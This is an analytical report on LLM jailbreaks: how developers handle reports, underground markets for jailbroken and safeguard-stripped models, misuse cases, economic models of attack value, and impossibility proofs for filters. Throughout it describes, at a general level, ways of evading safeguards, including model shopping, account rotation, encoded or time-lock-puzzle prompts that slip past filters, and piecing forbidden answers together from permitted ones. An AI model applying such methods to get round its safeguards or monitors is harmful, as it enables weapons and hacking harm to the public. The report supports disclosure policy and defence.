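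Keeping a jailbreak private earns no credit or bounty, but the jailbreak may work for longer. The Discord users chose this when they asked each other not to repost the Anarchy prompts. Secrecy suits people, including criminals, who want the model's answers more than recognition. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

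### What the developers offer

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote the most detailed criticism of the reporting system. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release and for governments afterwards. They know the reporting channels from experience, but people in their position would also benefit from better channels and more demand for outside testing.

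They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table combines their account with the two companies' published terms.

| Developer | Route | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Application and NDA |
| OpenAI | Public safety bounty | Case by case | Jailbreaks generally excluded |
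| Anthropic | Private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Up to $15,000 in the first round, more in later ones | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic | Public channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA; finder and company agree when to publish |
| Anthropic | Email | None promised | Few terms specific to jailbreaks |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form | None | No promise of action |
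| SpaceXAI | Email | None | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty |
| Meta | No dedicated route | None | Jailbreaks excluded from the reporting programme |

OpenAI does not routinely pay for jailbreaks outside its biology bounty. The public safety bounty it launched in March covers hijacked agents and ways to evade account bans, but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The company makes exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, and it runs occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. Someone with a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, like those AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol, would therefore need an exception or a suitable private campaign to be paid.

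Anthropic's policy for its general bug bounty, last updated in May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic invites people to report them by email with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. Email is still a much weaker option than the bounty. Anthropic promises in the policy to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but the policy is written for flaws in the company's code and infrastructure, so it is unclear whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent by email.

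This uncertainty matters because looking for a jailbreak usually breaks a company's acceptable use rules. A person who reports one also reveals that they broke the rules, and could lose their account or face legal action.

Anthropic's public channel for cyber jailbreaks has much better terms. Anyone can use it without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with the company, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic opened it when Fable 5 returned after the government-ordered suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why cyber reports get better terms than reports about biological or chemical weapons. The timing supports their conclusion, but the terms may also differ because software defenders have long shared details of flaws so that others can fix them, while few people have a legitimate use for the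 details of a chemical weapons jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the other three companies' official reporting programmes cover conventional security flaws, such as those that let someone steal data or access other people's accounts, but exclude jailbreaks. Google tells people to use the feedback tools in its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but warns that it may take no action. Both tools are designed for reporting a single bad answer and have no place to explain a method that could produce thousands more.

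SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

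Later Grok models resisted this jailbreak much better, so the company may have acted on the report without telling Barton-Cooper, though it has not confirmed this. Finders who aren't told about a fix can't tell whether there was one, which makes it hard to know when publishing would be safe.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some companies' silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a company might prefer not to acknowledge a report. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence that it happened at xAI, and an understaffed safety team could have produced the same result.

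Smaller companies often have no reporting system. Of 264 AI vendors whose policies researchers compared, 36% had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

### Secrecy before and after a fix

The argument for keeping a new jailbreak secret is that anyone can copy a published one and use it until the company patches it. If it produces instructions for a weapon, an attacker needs only a few hours to save them, and a later patch won't delete the saved copies.

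But secrecy protects people only if the company acts on private reports. Suppose a company would patch a privately reported jailbreak in 30 days and a published one in 3, and that 1,000 people would misuse the jailbreak if they learned of it through publication. Publishing would allow about 3,000 person-days of possible misuse (1,000 × 3). Secrecy would be worse only if more than about 100 attackers already had the jailbreak (100 × 30). If the company ignored private reports for a year, nine would be enough (9 × 365 = 3,285). Counting person-days gives every attacker equal weight, so it is less useful for a jailbreak that one person could use to kill thousands.

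Usually nobody knows how many attackers already have a given jailbreak, but people do discover similar ones independently. Barton-Cooper developed the jailbreak reported to xAI in September 2025. Pliny later posted one for GPT-5.2 that used similar techniques, apparently without knowing about the first. Barton-Cooper never published the full prompt but sent it to the affected developers who could be reached. Some fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new models without addressing it.

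Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, think a powerful jailbreak should stay private until the company fixes it. They object to NDAs that last indefinitely. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI said the NDA for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

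Under these terms, outsiders cannot see how long the companies take to fix jailbreaks, so they cannot judge whether patching is getting faster. Each company can also grade reports by standards that participants cannot see. A company that advertises how well its model survived outside testing has a reason to grade a jailbreak as minor, and the finder cannot publicly dispute the grade.

The NDAs may also prevent finders from warning other developers. A public notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates fixes for software flaws, describes a jailbreak called "Inception" that worked with identical wording on eight companies' products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If its finder had submitted it to only one company under an NDA, the other seven might have remained exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the current agreements would allow the finder to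 contact the other companies.

Strict terms can also put people off reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questioned why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell a company about its faults, especially with no guarantee of payment. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. One user with relevant interests wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few forum comments how many skilled people stayed away, but someone who expects to lose both the prize and the right to publish has little reason to take part.

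Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which NDAs would permanently cover full prompts and harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

It is hard to decide when a jailbreak is fixed. AISI's experts often got past OpenAI's patches for GPT-5.6 within hours, and FAR.AI built many of its jailbreaks from published ideas, so even a general description could help a skilled attacker after the patch. That is a good reason to limit technical detail, but not to hide the number of reports, their severity or the dates of the fixes.

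### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearing house, so that a finder could report a jailbreak once and reach every affected company. It would work in four steps:

1. The clearing house checks who the finder is and accepts the report, at any time of year.
2. Its staff and outside specialists grade the jailbreak on a scale that is the same for every developer.
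3. It tells all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and gives the companies a limited period to make a fix before anyone publishes.
4. It then pays the finder from a fund supplied by the companies, helps the finder publish with credit, and releases statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

The model for coordinating jailbreak reports is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. When it receives a report, it works with every affected company on a fix, then publishes an advisory. Because no company can suppress a finding indefinitely, each has a reason to finish its patch on time.

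This system suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, and users are safe from it once they install the update. A jailbreak patch may stop only some variants, and developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A deadline that forces publication could therefore expose a weakness that nobody can fix. Criminals and foreign governments would also want to steal the clearing house's collection of working jailbreaks for many companies' models.

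A clearing house could avoid some of this danger by publishing its statistics on schedule and holding back technical details for as long as necessary. It would still need cooperation from companies. The companies with the weakest safeguards would probably look worst in the statistics, so they have the least reason to join voluntarily.

Parts of the system already exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that a group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. This gives finders a way to report flaws that doesn't depend on any one company's bounty, but the project is at an early stage and developers don't have to engage with it.

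Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If one of them receives a jailbreak under an NDA, it may be able to warn the others even though the finder cannot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement, because outsiders currently cannot tell.

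Governments are also starting to receive jailbreak reports. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for independent testing. It also agreed to join a federal clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which a presidential order of June 2 had established. Officials may therefore learn about serious jailbreaks sooner, though finders still depend on Anthropic to decide which are significant enough to pass on.

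## Criminal use and the alternatives to a jailbreak

Criminals who want an AI model's help with an attack can, instead of finding their own jailbreak, copy a free one, rent a service built on somebody else's, or use a model that has no safeguards left. The value to them of finding their own depends on the price and quality of these alternatives.

### The underground market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of criminal AI services. It covered AI products offered on nine underground marketplaces and forums up to October 2023. Among 13,353 listings, 25 advertised services that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Those 25 covered 14 services from 11 sellers. Eight of the 14 services charged a monthly fee, from about $65 to $199. By comparison, a conventional computer worm on an underground forum cost $399.

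The researchers obtained nine of the services, seven by paying and two as free samples, and worked out what each one ran on.

| What the buyer got | Services | Price | Still working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 2 | 10 forum tokens each | 2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 2 | $65 and $90 a month | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, no jailbreak identified | 1 | $120 a month | 0 |
| Older OpenAI models that needed no jailbreak | 3 | $10, $150, and $0.78 per 50 messages | 0 |
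| An open-weight model without safeguards | 1 | $10 per 100 messages | 1 |

Four of the nine services depended on jailbreaks, and only one used an open-weight model. Sellers could hardly charge for the jailbreaks, because similar ones were free. The prompt behind the $65 service, for example, resembled one that anyone could copy from JailbreakChat. Lin and colleagues also found that public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to the paid services' output, so buyers were probably paying for convenience.

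Criminals also had many easier alternatives to a jailbreak. Researchers found 198 publicly available chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, a similar platform, that would produce some malicious content. All but two ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Many of these products worked badly, and the more expensive ones were not reliably better. Of the programs the paid services wrote to exploit two particular software flaws, 22 ran but none succeeded. In one test, 83 people recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5.

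Some sellers delivered nothing. WormGPT, the best-known service, took in $28,325 from 84 cryptocurrency payments in less than eight weeks. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and two other services but never received access, and other WormGPT buyers reported the same problem. Criminals were willing to pay for such a tool, but some of that money probably went to a fraud.

Sellers who relied on a commercial model could also lose their product overnight. When OpenAI retired its older models in January 2024, the three services built on them stopped working.

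### What sellers offer now

Sellers still repackage other companies' models. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, a service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two more tools from hacking forums, which the security company Cato Networks traced to a commercial model from xAI and a model from the French company Mistral.

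Access to a model is also for sale. Sophos, another security company, found sellers offering API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes people offering jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on the messaging app Telegram. It also quotes a Russian-language forum user who claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's system prompt a day after the model's release.

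These are advertisements and boasts. They show what sellers think buyers want, but not how many people bought anything or whether it worked.

The most detailed recent case is a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim, who joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum in March 2026 and posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus (Maor, 2026, *Cato CTRL Insights*). Trim claimed to earn a living from these methods but gave them away to win the trust of forum members.

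On June 21, Trim returned with a product that scans websites for security flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 assesses the most serious flaws, the open-weight model GLM-5 writes the reports on how to exploit them, and 14 conventional scanning tools do much of the remaining work. Trim claimed a scan took less than ten minutes. Trim offered the product free to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from it.

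Neither Maor nor Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports any paying customers or victims. The case shows that a capable person could turn a set of jailbreaks into a product in about three months, but not that the product succeeded.

Trim also said the tool used instructions adapted from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor considers this a significant escalation, because attackers who know a model's rules can look for ways around each one. The danger is probably smaller than Maor suggests, since Anthropic already publishes its system prompts and Fable 5's classifiers work separately from them.

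### Stolen keys and banned accounts

Developers see a different part of the problem because they can examine what people did with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five of the report's hacking cases.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state hackers | Spying on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole emails and drone technology |
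| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Finding exposed passwords and keys, then breaking into companies | Stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Finding unknown flaws in security products and attacking about 50 organisations | Stole student data and citizens' records |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Attacking 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets | Got inside at least 14 |
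| A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacking about 30 AI companies in four days | Had already stolen one AI company's keys, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

Stolen API keys appear in three of these cases. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic points out that attackers can resell stolen keys, and that using one makes somebody else pay for the computing and makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner.

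Account bans are less effective when attackers can easily replace the access they lose. Trim told forum members where to buy a Claude key for $4. At that price, replacing 100 keys lost while searching for a jailbreak would cost $400. Other attackers open more accounts. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who used software to register accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several companies.

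But sellers of cheap keys may cheat their buyers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude, secretly sent requests to a different model, and stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers. A key that works may last only until its owner notices the bill. Bans and the risk of fraud therefore still cost attackers something, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

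Refusals also slowed some users without stopping them. When Claude refused to help a firm building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. Google saw hackers use simple jailbreaks to get help finding software flaws, but reported that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models in early 2026.

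Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because Fable 5 was public for only about two of the nine months and a very good jailbreak might have escaped detection.

All of these cases were caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are not typical. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. It selected them from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to analyse, so this figure does not show how common such misuse is either.

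A developer also sees only what happens on its own models. Google found criminals with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and was highly confident that an AI model had helped them develop it. Google did not think the model was Gemini and did not name it. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any developer. Threat reports will therefore make commercial models look more important to criminals than they are.

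### Boko Haram's training sessions

The best evidence about terrorists comes from interviews. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria. According to *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich still found it hard to get people to talk about AI after working on the case for almost a decade.

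According to accounts summarised in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives visited the camps of the faction aligned with Islamic State between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. They brought laptops and taught the commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak AI tools. One session had about 30 to 50 participants. The rival faction received training through other contacts.

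Both factions then set up specialist AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions up to commanders or the unit. As a result, only a few people had to learn to jailbreak.

The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a model refused, they tried to get around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help, or tried another model. If a company blocked an account, they used another account. Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and plan attacks with fewer fighters.

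Juelich did not measure how much difference AI made or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Former members may have exaggerated or misremembered, and some of their questions were general enough not to need a jailbreak. Most of the use they described dates from 2024, and AI companies told The New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since then. The study did not test whether the same methods would work on newer models.

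The study shows that an armed group was willing to invest in jailbreaking. Some former members were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, though the group had so far used AI only for conventional warfare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the study as a reason to fix reporting channels quickly.

Trying several models helps an attacker even if each one refuses often. ASIS International cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, in which models refused 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. If six models each independently refused a given question 57% of the time, all six would refuse it only about 3% of the time (0.57⁶). The real chance is higher because models tend to refuse the same questions. Still, a group with accounts at six companies is limited mainly by how strict the most permissive model is.

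### Models with their safeguards removed

An attacker can also use an open-weight model that someone has altered to stop refusing requests. Running a large one used to require expensive hardware or some technical skill. Trim's guide suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run an unrestricted version of GLM-5.

*AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that a startup began renting out altered open-weight models in September, including a version of the newer GLM-5.3. This is easier for customers because the company runs the models on its own machines, so they need no special hardware. At Trim's price, the $20 monthly fee would pay for less than seven hours on a rented server.

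The startup sells openly to legitimate users, such as security testers, and offers logs of how customers use the models. A criminal might not want to leave such a record and might prefer to run a model privately, which is also getting easier. Mills cites a test in May by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, in which existing tools removed the safeguards from Google and Meta models in less than ten minutes.

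### What a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

These substitutes limit what an attacker should be willing to pay for a jailbreak. Suppose the attacker expects to gain *G* from a task with the guarded model and *S* with an unguarded one, and that the unguarded model costs *c*. If the guarded model's ordinary fees are small, the most the jailbreak is worth is

*G* − *S* + *c*

For a phishing campaign that would earn $2,000 with either model, *G* and *S* are equal, so the jailbreak is worth no more than the $20 subscription it replaces. Jailbreaking even Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests at $58, would therefore not be worthwhile.

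The limit is much higher when the guarded model is better at the task. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies had earlier tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. If such a theft brought in $1.5 million, a model that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth an extra $15,000. That is slightly more than FAR.AI's minimum estimate of $14,200 for jailbreaking Claude Fable 5. An attacker who could reuse the jailbreak on several victims before the company patched it could afford to spend more.

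Criminals seem to value better models. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the older OpenAI models behind some of the 2023 services wrote better malicious code and phishing emails than two open-weight models. Trim used Claude for the most serious flaws and GLM-5 for report writing. The criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen ways to get access to it. Google also reports that criminals and state-linked hackers still use commercial models, even though underground alternatives exist.

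The advantage lasts only until an open-weight model becomes good enough for the same task, but the delay gives software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare. After that, stronger safeguards on the original model no longer prevent the harm, because attackers can download the open-weight model instead. Strong safeguards are therefore most useful on the most capable models, and for tasks that no downloadable model can do well.

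### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can try to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Unlike a classifier or an account ban, this still has an effect after someone downloads the model, and it doesn't depend on refusals that a jailbreak could bypass.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data probably has a limited effect on hacking, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving that a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for everyone else. It may work better for biological or chemical weapons, where an attacker depends more on specialised facts. Even then, someone with the missing material could train the model on it or include it in a prompt. That would take more knowledge and effort than copying a jailbreak from a forum, which could stop a novice but probably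 not a well-funded group.

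## Economic models and impossibility results

What a jailbreak is worth also depends on how many times people can use it before the company patches it. A simple model makes this precise. Let *G* be the expected gain from one use, beyond what the attacker could get from an unguarded model. Let *C* be the cost of that use in fees and time, and *K* the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows. The jailbreak cost *F* to find, and people use it *u* times a day for *L* days. An attack then pays when

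*G* > *C* + *K* + *F* ÷ (*uL*)

The last term is each use's share of the search cost. The table shows this share using FAR.AI's average price for Grok 4.5 and its minimum estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cost to find the jailbreak | Share if used once | Share if used 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| $58 | $58 | 5.8 cents |
| $14,200 | $14,200 | $14.20 |

If each use earns $20 after fees and penalties, the $58 jailbreak pays for itself on the third use and the $14,200 one on the 710th. A high search cost therefore deters someone with one small job much more than a group with hundreds of victims.

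The formula gives an average, but people rarely share the cost equally. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum bears none of *F*, and a hobbyist who enjoys the search may not count those hours as a cost.

### Why a small group may do best

Sharing raises *u*, but it also shortens *L*, because more use gives the company more chances to notice. Suppose an unused jailbreak would last 200 days on average before some unrelated change broke it, and each use has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a patch. The expected life in days is then

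*L* = 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.001*u*)

The next table assumes that each person uses the jailbreak once a day, earns $50 per use after other costs, and pays an equal share of a $14,200 search.

| People sharing | Expected life | Total uses | Uses per person | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 days | 167 | 167 | −$5,867 |
| 10 | 67 days | 667 | 67 | $1,913 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 995 | 1 | $36 |

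A person who uses a jailbreak alone does not gain enough from it to justify the search. If a thousand people share the jailbreak, their combined gain would justify the search, but their use makes it stop working within a day. A group of ten does far better than either, which would explain why some Discord groups asked members to keep their prompts private.

Gleave described the same trade-off to The Cognitive Revolution. He compared a jailbreak to a zero-day, a software flaw the defender does not yet know about. An attacker can quietly exploit a zero-day on a few systems, but exploiting it on millions alerts people, who then patch it.

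In this example, a jailbreak yields at most about 1,000 uses in total, however widely people share it. If the company became ten times better at detecting jailbreaks, the limit would fall to about 100 uses, and each use would have to earn at least $142 to cover the cost of the search. At $50 per use, no group of any size would then make a profit. Better monitoring can therefore deter attackers as effectively as a safeguard that costs ten times more to break.

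A company can also raise the penalty. Gleave suggested requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use the latest model. A banned user would lose whatever remained of it. If each use carries a 10% chance of a ban, the expected penalty per use is 40 cents for someone who bought a stolen key for $4, and up to $50 for someone who paid the deposit. Unlike an identity check, a deposit would not require users to say who they are, but it would do little against stolen keys because the victim would have paid the deposit.

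The model suits fraud and extortion better than terrorism, where a few answers may be enough and profit may not matter.

### Anderson's argument for the attacker

The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage comes from Anderson's 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*. Anderson supposes that the Windows 2000 operating system contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

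With a million bugs to find, one turns up every 1,000 hours. In the first year Paddy finds one and Brian finds 10,000. Brian's are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed the one Paddy found. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of a match, a tenfold error that understates Brian's disadvantage.) After ten years, Paddy has found ten bugs and Brian has found about a tenth of the total. The chance that Brian has found all ten of Paddy's is about one in ten billion.

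A company that tried to list every jailbreak in advance would in some ways be in Brian's position. FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and AISI's experts kept finding new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones.

But unlike most jailbreakers, Paddy can test his attacks in private, on his own copy of Windows. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the company's machines and can lose their account over a failed one. The company also does not have to find a jailbreak before attackers do, since it can notice somebody using it.

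Patches also reach users faster on hosted models. Anderson's later textbook, *Security Engineering*, describes how attackers keep exploiting a software flaw against users who have not installed the patch. But when a company updates the classifier on a hosted model, it protects every conversation at once. Anderson's original argument applies much better to downloaded models, which attackers can test in private and developers cannot patch.

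The example also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If some are much easier, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same ones first. If Paddy's bug took 10 million hours to find on average instead of a billion, Brian would have a 63% chance of finding it within a year.

Security researchers have argued for years over whether patching eventually leaves few flaws to find. According to Anderson's textbook, Eric Rescorla thought that removing one bug made little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter then found that the rate of newly reported flaws in the core of the OpenBSD operating system fell over six years. The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. AISI's longer jailbreak times suggest that easy jailbreaks are running out on some models, but attackers in Gray Swan's contest showed no sign of running out of ideas. Each new model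 may also introduce new flaws.

### Removing many weaknesses at once

Anderson considered three ways out for the defender. Only 1% of the bugs might matter for security, in which case Paddy would need 100 helpers, or people to trade with. One fix, such as a new compiler (the software that turns code into a working program), might remove a large share of the bugs. Or the defender could make the critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly.

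Fixing many weaknesses at once is probably the most promising of these approaches for jailbreaks, since retraining a classifier after one report can also block new variants. Limiting classifiers to a few subjects, such as chemical weapons, also gives the defender less to check.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models this idea as a game. The defender commits to a response, and the attacker then chooses the best next prompt. Before answering, the defender simulates similar prompts and looks for any that would succeed. Blocking one prompt is "fragile safety" if many similar prompts still work. The defender aims for a state in which the attacker gains nothing from small changes to a prompt.

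This is a useful definition of a good patch, but the game cannot show whether an attack is worth the effort. If a jailbreak succeeds, the attacker scores 1 and the defender scores −1; otherwise both score 0. Searching costs the attacker nothing, so the attacker never has a financial reason to stop. The defender also gets the same score for blocking a harmless request as for answering it, so refusing every request would be a perfect strategy. A model meant to guide a company would need to include the cost of searching and the loss from refusing harmless requests.

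### The weakest link

However well a company protects its own model, it can still fail to prevent harm if another company's model will give the same help. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who meet a refusal could "shop around". For a task that several models can do equally well, the relevant *F* is the lowest price among them. If Grok 4.5 can do the task, the price is $58, no matter how much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards.

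Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Anderson's textbook traces the idea to Jack Hirshleifer, who described an island where each family maintained one section of the flood wall, so everyone's safety depended on the laziest family. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems and compared it with cases where security depends on the best single effort or on the sum of everyone's efforts. Adding people helps when security depends on the sum, but hurts when it depends on the weakest effort. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of releasing a capable model with poor safeguards, the chance of at least one such model would be 34% with four developers and 65% with ten.

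Trying several models still takes time and gives attackers more chances to get caught. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker tries to find a vulnerable model before giving up or doing enough to alert security staff. Companies would improve their chances of winning that race if they shared information about banned users.

Incentives make the problem worse. Anderson's textbook cites work by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore on defences that benefit only the people who buy them, because attackers move on to easier targets. An AI company that drives attackers to a competitor protects its own reputation, but the public may be no safer.

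Anderson's 2001 paper gives an example from banking. When American customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks did. If AI companies do not pay for the harm that jailbreaks cause, some will probably spend too little on preventing them or spend the money badly.

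### What the impossibility results prove

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that certain safeguards can never be perfect. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can shrink the bad part's weight, α, but usually leaves it above zero. A suitable prompt raises that weight sentence by sentence, much as each new piece of evidence can raise the odds that a suspect is guilty.

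They proved that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part:

length = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

Here β measures how much the two parts differ per sentence, and ε is how far the model's average behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1, may remain from that of the bad part. For Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about one to seven sentences. Because the formula uses a logarithm, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds at most about one and a half sentences.

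Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make the remaining bad behaviour easier to trigger. In their Llama experiments, β was about five times higher after safety training than before it, and a higher β means a shorter prompt can trigger the behaviour. They tested traits such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views, but not help with weapons.

The proof assumes that the bad part has some weight α, differs clearly from the good part and behaves badly after any prompt. If a developer removed the behaviour completely, α would be zero and the result would not apply. The theorem covers only the model itself, not separate classifiers or account bans.

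*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins its study of filters with Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, so a filter cannot reliably recognise all malicious code. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real computers, but the paper cites virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

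Their other proof does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a user and a model can use any reversible code, and the filter has no information about which one. Any innocent-looking answer could then be an encoded forbidden answer, so a filter that must catch every one has to block everything or allow everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes. Companies also don't need to meet such a strict standard, since they can block text that looks encoded and accept some false refusals. A classifier that processes the question and answer together may also have the user's explanation of the code.

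Glukhov and colleagues also showed how someone can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones. For example, the library chatbot must not reveal endings, but a reader could ask it in separate conversations which characters survive, who inherits the house and who leaves the country, then work out who the murderer is. No filter that judges each answer separately can prevent this without blocking many ordinary questions. The method is more useful to experts than to novices, because the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. The researchers recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by limiting who gets access and monitoring what users do over time.

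*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can get a harmful request past a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The attacker hides the request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computing time to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the prompt looks innocent to the filter. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.

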